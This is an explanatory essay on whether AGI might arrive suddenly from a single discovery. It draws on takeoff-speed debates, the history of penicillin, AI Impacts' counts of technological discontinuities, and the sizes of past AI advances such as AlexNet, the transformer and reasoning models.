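The brain's existence is strong evidence that the method is possible, but weak evidence that anyone will find it soon. People always knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but they couldn't tell from this when humans would do it. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades, and Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of how its layers work contradict each other. The brain may also need few resources to run only because its design evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If much of that evolution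 went into innate drives and learning rules that the genome encodes compactly but researchers can't easily read, the core could be simple to write down and still very hard to discover.

Byrnes's premise about language models looks weaker than it did in 2025. He had expected them to remain research tools on a level with search engines, but AI systems helped find the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reported in November 2026. Language models still haven't founded a billion-dollar company by themselves, though. Byrnes had cited the hypothesis, which had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a valuable discovery can still take a long time. That point stands even if the proof is correct.

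### The technologies that stayed distant

Examples of technologies that arrived soon after an expert called them distant are a biased sample, because people don't tell anecdotes about the experts who said "fifty years" and were right. Other technologies have taken longer than experts predicted. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies a power grid. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but by 1985 they could not. In a MetaFilter thread about Yudkowsky's essay, also titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a commenter wrote that AI had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive.

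Yudkowsky anticipated the objection. He claims that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is a poor guide to the date. He doesn't claim that a technology called fifty years away usually arrives in two. This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument, because the Wright and Rutherford examples then show only that an early arrival is possible, not that it is likely. To show that it is likely, one would have to collect technologies that experts had called distant, including those that never arrived and that everyone has forgotten, and count how many arrived early.

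Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have invented them many years before. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcase wheels were an obvious idea that people missed for decades, but they required no new science and few people were looking. By contrast, thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better ways to build AI.

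### Unknown dates can also be late

If nobody can say when a discovery will come, it may come much later than expected as well as much sooner. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is far away. Not knowing is just as different from knowing that AI is close. Someone who had confidently forecast 2045 and then came to believe that AGI depended on an undiscovered idea should move some probability to 2030, but also some to 2100.

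The same page tries to show that forecasters mainly err by underestimating progress. Metaculus' forecast for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, so AI repeatedly improved faster than the forecasters expected. But by July 2026 the date had moved only to October 2032. The forecasters seem to have largely stopped underestimating progress, at least in their own judgement. The surprises of 2021 to 2023 also came mostly from ever larger language models, so they are weak evidence of how often a single discovery brings a sudden advance.

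A better reply is that, if AGI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, preparing too early wastes some money but preparing too late could be fatal. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers detect an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start preparing at once. This is a good argument for preparing, and it may justify a great deal of work even if the chance of disaster is only ten per cent, but it has no bearing on whether AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030 or 2100.

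### Would a worse version come first?

Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden arrival in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the period in which AI goes from merely useful to far more capable than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the successor to Robin Hanson, who had argued for gradual change in an earlier debate.

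Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would already be enormously valuable, so its makers would use it, and the world would have been changing for years by the time the best version arrived. He predicted specifically that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at roughly today's rate of 3% a year, it takes 23 years. On this view, a discovery might surprise the person who made it, but everyone else would first see its effects in a series of improving products.

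Responding to Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange, Yudkowsky agrees that there is always an earlier version but denies that it must have had nearly as much effect. An hour before the Chicago reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it was useless for producing power. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. The year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with all but one of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. In each case, the technology had to cross a threshold before it was worth much, and a design 95% of the way there achieved little.

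Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, which has nearly the same brain design as a person but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, whereas developers will try to make every version of their AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks it misses his point. A fairly small change to the brain allowed humans to master thousands of fields their ancestors had never encountered, so he concludes that small changes with enormous effects must exist and that AI researchers could come across one.

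Whether a breakthrough is sudden probably depends on how many people are close to it and how much money they have. The Wrights were two bicycle makers paying their own way, so it isn't surprising that nobody was selling a slightly worse aeroplane in 1902. AI companies have large teams looking for anything that improves their products, and they would use a half-working method if it helped. Byrnes' scenario therefore requires the companies to ignore the right approach until very late. He expects them to, because he thinks the work will look like a niche academic subject with little to offer compared with language models. But Sutskever and LeCun both run companies devoted to finding new methods, so the search is no longer confined to little-known academic fields.

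A comment on Byrnes' essay applies Christiano's reasoning to a brain-like method. The commenter argues that the first working version would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing as the brain. Someone would run it on a huge cluster, and might combine it with a language model, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter also doubts that a simple core means a short project, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet they took many years to develop. Byrnes treats AlphaZero's improvement from skilled human play to far beyond it as needing almost nothing extra, but the commenter estimates that it would take 30 to 300 times more computing.

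Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the new method do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain does it. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models improved in a long series of steps because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like system wouldn't need.

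Much of this depends on his guess about hardware. If the method first works on ten chips, then 300 times as much computing is 3,000 chips, which a large company could assign to it in a day. If it first works on 100,000 chips, 300 times as much is 30 million, which would require building new factories and power stations. Byrnes' sudden jump is therefore more plausible if the method needs few chips from the start, and the commenter's slower growth if it needs many at first. New methods are usually inefficient at first, so the commenter seems more likely to be right about the order of events.

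*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that "slow" in this debate means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could reach any given level of AI earlier than a sudden one would. If an inefficient version of a new method is already useful on a big cluster, companies will have it sooner than they would have had an efficient version that runs on one chip, and they can use it to look for the next improvement.

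The two men's forecasts illustrate that how suddenly advanced AI arrives is a separate question from how soon. Byrnes expects the more sudden arrival, but in 2025 he said it was "probably" 5 to 25 years away and doubted that anyone would get there in under five. In November 2026, Christiano, who argued for gradual change, gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down.

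## Do penicillin and other historical jumps support the argument?

Penicillin supports the argument only in part. Nobody could have predicted Fleming's discovery, but fifteen years passed before there was enough of the drug to treat an army. American deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases penicillin cures, fell quickly but without a sudden drop. Some other technologies did jump, a few by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but most of those jumps didn't come from a new discovery.

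### From a mouldy plate to a drug

In the summer of 1928 Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, went on holiday and left some plates of staphylococci, bacteria that often infect wounds, on his workbench. When he came back, mould had grown on one of the plates, and the area around the mould had no bacteria. He found that the mould made a substance that killed several dangerous kinds of bacteria, which he called penicillin. He published his results in 1929.

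Penicillin was unstable, and Fleming had no chemistry laboratory to help him purify it. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, writes that nobody made any progress towards isolating it as a drug for a decade, although Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked. According to Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated newborns' eye infections with penicillin in 1930, but hardly anyone explored its use in patients for the next ten years.

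Doctors already had a few drugs that killed bacteria inside the body. Salvarsan, an arsenic compound that Paul Ehrlich introduced in 1910, treated syphilis, and for twenty years it and a close relative were the only such drugs. Then Gerhard Domagk found that a dye called Prontosil worked against infections in animals. In 1935 French scientists showed that the body turns Prontosil into a simpler compound, sulfanilamide, which became the first of the sulfa drugs. Chemists at Bayer had made sulfanilamide in 1908, as *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance* notes, 27 years before anyone knew it was a drug.

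The success of the sulfa drugs revived interest in finding other antibacterial drugs. At Oxford, the biochemist Ernst Chain came across Fleming's paper and suggested isolating penicillin, and in 1939 his supervisor, Howard Florey, assembled a team. Norman Heatley worked on growing the mould in quantity, and Chain purified the penicillin. In May 1940 (Gaynes gives the year as 1939), they infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman who had abscesses all over his body. He improved dramatically within a day, but the penicillin ran out and he died a few weeks later.

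British drug companies were too busy with war work to make penicillin on a large scale, so Florey and Heatley took the mould to the United States in June 1941. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers fed it corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and got far more penicillin than the Oxford team ever had. Another strain, from a mouldy cantaloupe, produced six times as much as Fleming's. Drug companies also learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes, by stirring the liquid and bubbling air through it. At the end of 1942 the United States had enough penicillin for fewer than 100 patients, but by September 1943 it had enough for the Allied forces. Civilians could get it by 1946, according to *Alexander Fleming* (Gerberi, 2024), and the price of a dose fell from $20 in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later.

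### How much of it was luck?

Fleming was certainly lucky. The spore probably came from a laboratory downstairs that studied moulds. An unusually cool spell gave the mould time to grow before a heat wave made the bacteria grow, so the penicillin reached the bacteria while they were young enough for it to kill. Most moulds would have had no effect. Charles Thom, the mould expert at Peoria, found only one other strain that made penicillin in his collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains. Fleming had also been about to throw the plate away. Chain had some luck too, because his building already had Fleming's mould, which Florey's predecessor had requested years earlier for a different purpose.

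But both Fleming and the Oxford team were looking for something of this kind. During the First World War Fleming had seen that antiseptics damaged soldiers' white blood cells and often did more harm than good, and he wanted a substance that would kill bacteria without hurting the patient. In 1921 he noticed bacteria disappearing around some nasal mucus on a plate. This led him to lysozyme, a natural antibacterial substance that turned out to be useless against the bacteria that cause serious disease. So when he saw a clear area around the mould in 1928, he knew the mould might be producing another antibacterial substance. Chain found the 1929 paper while searching for past research on natural substances that fight bacteria.

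Other people had made similar observations, and little came of them. *The Cell Wall, Cell Membrane and Virulence Factors of Staphylococcus aureus* mentions the ancient practice of putting mouldy bread on infections, and John Burdon-Sanderson's report in 1870 that bacteria did not grow in culture fluid covered with mould. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, points to a Wikipedia page of such cases. The lucky observation was less rare than the usual story suggests. It was much rarer for someone with the right interests to have the chemists and money to follow it up, and that is easier to forecast than a chance observation.

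### How long the drug took

Penicillin took more than twelve years to get from Fleming's culture plate to its trial on a policeman, and fifteen to reach the Allied forces in sufficient supply. A doctor who said in August 1928 that such a drug was fifteen years away would have been right, even though Fleming made his discovery within weeks. Similarly, an expert who says that AGI is decades away could be right even if somebody has the missing idea next month.

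For about ten of those fifteen years, though, hardly anyone was working on penicillin. The Allies had their supply about four years after Florey's team started. The war brought in money and led rival companies to share what they knew, and much of the equipment already existed. According to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, manufacturers were already growing moulds in large vats to make acids for food and drink, and Pfizer had been making citric acid from a mould since 1919. In Byrnes' scenario, a new AI method would likewise run on data centres that already exist.

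So penicillin suggests a development lag (the time between a discovery and a product that works at scale) of either fifteen years or four. Four years is the better guide for AI if companies would recognise a good idea quickly, because they already have the researchers, money and machines. Fifteen is better if the idea would look unpromising for a long time, as Byrnes expects. Part of the lag may already have passed. By 1938 the key idea for penicillin had been in print for nine years, and the missing idea for AGI could likewise be in a paper that few people have taken seriously.

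### Looking for a jump in syphilis

A drug can take years to develop and still cause a sudden improvement once hospitals have it. Some doctors remembered penicillin this way. *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology* quotes one of them: "One day we could not save lives, or hardly any lives." The next day, he said, they could save them across a wide range of diseases.

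In *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), AI Impacts looked for substantial jumps in four measures of progress against syphilis: the number of US cases, the number of deaths, how well treatment worked, and the total burden of treatment on patients, including money, time and side effects. It counted an improvement as a substantial jump if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

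The figures for deaths are the best of the four, and they contain no such jump between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from the trend came in about 1940 and equalled five years of progress. Penicillin can't have caused it, because two years later there was still only enough American penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis, with testing and special clinics, had begun in 1938 and may explain some of the early fall in deaths. AI Impacts finds the timing strange and says it may have misunderstood something.

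The number of reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. The biggest single change, in 1944, equalled four years of progress at the earlier rate. But the figures start in 1941, so that earlier rate is based on only three years, and penicillin may already have affected some of them.

Penicillin doesn't seem to have worked better than the older combination of arsenic and bismuth for patients who completed the course. The older treatment cured more than 90% of them, while good early results with penicillin were around 85%. But the older treatment meant about a year of injections with serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients received enough. If these figures are comparable, which AI Impacts did not check, the older treatment cured about 23% of the people who started it (0.25 ×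 0.9) and penicillin about 85%.

Penicillin looks very much like a jump. Grace thought it might be worth thirty or more years of progress if little had improved since Salvarsan, but she couldn't find the figures to test this. AI Impacts later guessed that penicillin brought no large jump in the full cost of treatment. But the group defines "large" as at least a hundred years of progress, so its guess doesn't rule out a thirty-year jump.

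A jump would also have been hard to see in syphilis, because the disease already had a drug that worked, Salvarsan. The treatment before Salvarsan was mercury, which poisoned many patients. A graph of survival from bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves, might look very different, because that disease was almost always fatal before penicillin. National death figures also depend on how fast factories and clinics can expand, so they would probably have changed gradually even if penicillin was a sudden improvement.

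### How to measure a jump

The syphilis study is part of a much bigger project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. Kokotajlo was one of its main authors. The project covers 38 trends in fields from bridges to explosives, although Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also gives the number as 37.

The group found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. These came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten of the events caused a jump that was worth more than a century of progress and was "robust", meaning clearly outside the earlier trend. An earlier summary of the project lists a total of 68 jumps, which shouldn't be compared with the 63 events.

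Superconductors are a good example of how the method works. These materials carry electricity without any resistance, but only when they are very cold, and physicists have tried to find ones that work at higher temperatures. Until 1986 the record rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record was 35 K in 1986 and 93 K in 1987. The calculation has three steps:

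- The gain was 93 − 35 = 58 K.
- At the earlier rate, this would have taken 58 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 141 years.
- It took one year, so the jump was worth about 140 years.

The result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. After the jump, the record rose by about 5.7 K a year. If it had been rising that fast before, a gain of 58 K would have equaled just over ten years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves about nine, too few for a substantial jump. The slower the earlier trend, the smaller the improvement needed for a century-long jump.

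The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts estimates that this was about 400 years of progress if ships had been growing along a straight line or an exponential curve. But naval ships seem to have been growing along an even steeper curve, and measured against that, the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Researchers judged which curve fitted and normally considered only straight lines and exponentials, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

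### The ten largest jumps

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
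| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
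| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of these historical jumps, only nuclear weapons and superconductors closely followed a discovery in basic science. Several of the others happened because somebody chose to build something much bigger than usual. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city.

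Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic, where a technology doesn't count until it can make the whole crossing. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners six years later. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes took another sixteen years to gain enough range, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rockets could have predicted the similar jump with missiles.

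AI could jump in this way. Its reliability might improve steadily for years without replacing any workers, then reach the level at which a company can let it do a whole job unsupervised. Employment would then change suddenly, but the change wouldn't be unexpected in the way the discovery of penicillin was, because people measuring reliability would have seen it coming.

A jump often marks the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that she checked this only quickly. Some jumps were not followed by faster progress. After the tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

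### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

Nuclear weapons are the most impressive of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to about twice its power for the same weight, which is two doublings. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a gain of about eleven more doublings that would have taken some 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years, or over 3,000 with other assumptions about the earlier trend.

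The jump was so large because splitting atoms releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction. Even a crude first bomb was far more powerful than the best ordinary explosive. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to think the bomb plausible from about 1939, and the United States then made an enormous effort to build it, spending the equivalent of roughly 1% of a year's national output. The bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and anyone who followed the physics in 1939 had several years' warning.

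People who compare AI with nuclear weapons don't always mean this jump. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky compares a single AI system improving itself with a nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive when someone adds a little more fuel. A system might do this even if AI technology had improved gradually up to that point, just as a pile could still have become critical if explosives had improved smoothly.

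Measured by explosive power per dollar, the nuclear bomb may not have been an improvement at all. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while ordinary TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The average for the nuclear bombs was about $111,000 a ton when the cost of developing them and building the factories is included. The comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb, but there is still no sign of a sudden gain.

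AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests one reason, which is that people who care a lot about a measure search hard for improvements and find many small ones, so progress tends to be smooth. The results for other trends fit this fairly well. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all the others averaged 0.7. AI companies care a great deal about their systems' abilities and running costs, so this supports Christiano's case for gradual progress. But an army that wants to destroy a city with one aeroplane cares about weight as well as cost, and for that purpose nuclear weapons were a real jump.

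High-temperature superconductors are probably the best support for the argument from sudden discovery. The accepted theory, for which its developers had won a Nobel Prize, seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that worked at about 35 K. That was only a little above the record, but it led other researchers to try similar materials. Within a year the record had almost tripled, passing 90 K, which a physicist in 1985 would have had good reasons to call impossible.

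The practical results took much longer. Decades after the discovery, most hospital MRI scanners still use older superconductors that need far more cooling, because the new ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire. Penicillin, by contrast, changed medicine without causing any jump that AI Impacts could confirm. So a measured jump is a poor guide to a discovery's importance.

### How often do technologies jump?

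AI Impacts found at least one robust jump of a century or more in 32% of its trends. That figure is best treated as a loose upper limit on the share of all technologies with such jumps, because the group went looking for them. It collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then chose cases that looked promising and for which it could find data. Discover Magazine's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the group offered $50 to $500 for strong examples.

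The trends averaged about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or one jump in a thousand years. This average is also less reliable than it looks, because it gives a trend with a century of data as much weight as one with several thousand years. Pooling the years from all the trends gives about 0.02%.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids most of the selection problem by starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. After reading about each one, its author judged that 12 (24%) had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. The technologies that jumped took an average of 88 years to do so, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That implies a yearly chance of a jump of about 1% for a technology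 that will jump at some point, or 0.1% for one picked at random.

The two estimates match, but neither strongly confirms the other. The second depends on one person's quick judgements and on his guess that a third would meet the standard. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. If any one of those jumps, the whole entry counts as a jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower.

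However, the strict standard probably excludes some real jumps. Book prices dropped sharply after the invention of the printing press, but Grace does not count this as robust because the data are poor and prices seem to have dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The LessWrong post calls this exclusion hard to accept. For AI, it raises its estimate to a 30% chance of a large and robust jump at some point, with a 2% chance each year if one is going to happen, or 0.6% a year overall. It acknowledges having no principled way of choosing these numbers.

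Over a decade, 0.1% a year adds up to 1% and 0.6% a year to about 6%. Neither figure is the chance that AGI will arrive by surprise in the next ten years. An AI system could jump by a century of progress on some measure and still be far from human level. A much smaller jump could also be enough for a surprise, since a discovery that brought AGI forward by fifteen years would prove someone who expects it in 2042 badly wrong. Counting jumps of at least ten years instead of a hundred doesn't change the rate much, though, because 14 of the 20 robust ten-year jumps AI Impacts found were worth at least a century.

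These studies also compare new records with earlier trends, while the argument from sudden discovery is about what experts expected. A discovery can surprise experts without departing far from the trend, as in 1986, when a small rise in the record temperature for superconductivity upset an established theory. So even a reliable estimate of how often jumps occur couldn't replace a count of how often technologies arrived long before experts expected them.

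AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that jumps of more than about ten years' progress are rare on measures that people naturally care about. The group is not convinced by arguments that AGI will be an exception, but it doesn't think they are clearly wrong. Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she used to think, but still not very common.

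One reader of the LessWrong post thinks the distinction between smooth and sudden progress is almost useless. He argues that a historian who does enough research can find some graph on which nearly any development looks smooth, even one that surprised everyone outside a small group of specialists. He asks whether European progress in building large ships seemed gradual to the Aztecs. A doctor who first received penicillin in 1943 could reasonably have called it sudden, although Florey had been working on it for four years and anyone with a good library could have read about it since 1929.

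## Have AI's own advances been sudden?

AI's best-known breakthroughs each delivered a few years of progress at once, going by rough calculations from published figures. That is well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. But AI was already improving quickly, so a few years of progress is a large improvement. Scores on individual tests have also risen much more abruptly than broader measures.

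### Deep networks for images

In 2012 a program called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories and get five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton.

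AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across a picture. Each layer of detectors works on the output of the layer before, so early layers respond to edges and later ones to things like wheels or faces. The program learns its detectors during training rather than having them written by hand. It calculates how much each of its weights contributed to a wrong answer and adjusts them all slightly, a procedure called backpropagation.

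Researchers had known the main ideas for decades. LeCun used such a network to read handwritten digits in 1989. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 at the same size but with modern training techniques, it made 60% fewer errors. AlexNet also used some newer techniques, but the main difference was that it was much bigger. Its makers had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards designed for video games. *AI Generations* (2025) describes the decades up to the 2010s as a time when progress depended mainly on new algorithms, and less on data and computing power. AlexNet fits that description poorly, since its central idea had been around for 23 years before anyone had enough of either.

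The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points. At that rate, AlexNet's gain of 10.5 points would have taken a little over four years. One year is too little to establish a trend, but AI Impacts also studied this competition and found no jump equal to ten years of progress. AlexNet was also a crude first version. The winning error rate was below 4% by 2015, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that later networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing.

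### The transformer

Before 2017, many of the best language systems were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from the 1990s. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. It can't look back at earlier words, and they fade from the summary. Each step also has to wait for the one before, so adding processors speeds up the reading very little.

In 2014 researchers introduced attention, a way for translation systems to look back at the original sentence. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues at Google dropped the word-by-word reading and kept attention. Their transformer compares every word in a passage with the others and learns which ones are relevant to it. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the transformer can link "it" directly to "trophy". During training, a computer can make all these comparisons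 at once.

The transformer's gain looked modest in 2017. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, compared with about 26.4 for the best earlier system. Its main advantage appeared when companies built much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much computing it took to train small LSTMs and transformers to predict text equally well. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both sets of results to the amount of computing that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

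The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which multiplies it by 69 in three years. The gain from switching to the transformer was therefore equal to about three years of this growth.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both techniques were already familiar. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models did better on hard problems when a prompt led them to write out their steps, and DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to train AlphaGo.

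Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gain from reasoning training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It first worked out how the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models rose with training. It then calculated how much more initial training GPT-4o, an ordinary model, would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was around ten times, but the true figure could be anywhere from one to a hundred. The reasoning training itself probably increased the computing used by less than 20%.

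A tenfold gain equals about twenty months of growth in computing at 4.1-fold a year. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning, because a reasoning model can write ten to twenty times as much text for each answer. In the one case where Epoch AI could separate the effects of training and longer reasoning, they contributed about equally.

The gain was also uneven. On Codeforces, a programming-contest site, an early reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, while GPT-4o reached the 11th, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. But Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests it examined, and OpenAI reportedly saw little improvement on personal writing.

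### From paper to wide use

| Advance | An older idea behind it | First published or released | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Network that reads digits, 1989 | Late 2012 | Google's photo search, mid-2013 |
| Transformer | Attention in translation, 2014 | June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019; ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Reasoning models | Prompting a model to write out its steps, 2022 | September 2024 | Millions of daily users by October 2025 |

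In both cases where the lag was short, the company could put the new method into a product people were already using. Google had a photo service and OpenAI had a chatbot. The transformer took five years to reach most of the public because companies first had to build far larger models and find out what people wanted from them.

Reasoning models became ordinary very quickly. When the *International AI Safety Report*, a review backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025, they were a recent development of uncertain importance. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all the major general-purpose models used the method, and they called reasoning models "background infrastructure". Rivals also copied the idea quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI's.

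These lags run from an idea to a useful product. Nobody can measure the lag from an idea to AGI, and two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed in October 2025 about how short it could be.

### Could a new method reach AGI in seven years?

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that even if someone soon found an approach to replace language models, going from first conception to working AGI within seven years would be extremely unlikely.

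Steven Byrnes replied that AI's recent progress would have sounded absurd in 2018. By 2025, a method described in a paper or two had absorbed hundreds of billions of dollars, and AI, which in 2018 couldn't pass a school science test for 13-year-olds, was solving new Olympiad problems. Byrnes thinks a new method could now advance even faster, because researchers have far more computing power, better software and many more specialists.

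Bouchard replied that the example works against Byrnes, because language models still weren't AGI after seven years. People who expected them to get there soon mostly thought it would take another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen in total. And if language models never become AGI, their history shows only that a lot can happen in seven years. Another forum user, titotal, doubted that today's tools would help much with a very different method, since engineers have tuned them for the current one. Byrnes agreed that some wouldn't carry over, but pointed out that AI researchers had benefited from software for running programs across many machines, which was originally built for other purposes.

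No method has yet gone from obscurity to AGI in seven years, as Bouchard points out, but that doesn't make it extremely unlikely. When Byrnes asked for a reason to think it was, Bouchard cited an intuition from watching the field. Byrnes's suggestion to start near even odds is also a guess.

How sudden an advance looks depends largely on the starting date. Byrnes starts in 2018, when OpenAI published its first GPT model, although the transformer was already a year old and the attention mechanism was four years old. Bouchard counts 41 years from an early form of backpropagation to AlexNet. Similarly, penicillin took fifteen years counting from Fleming's discovery, but only four from the start of serious work. Seven years is a reasonable guess for a method that large companies have already adopted, but it is probably too short for one that everyone still ignores.

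### Why single tests jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.50% around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with different supporting software, which managed the model's working notes using a method OpenAI designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure.

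Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed much less abruptly. It combines many tests into one score for each model, after estimating how hard each test is. The website Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI finds a linear rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Astra, which doubled the best score on ARC-AGI-3, scored 167 on the index. This was 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, and only slightly above the index's trend.

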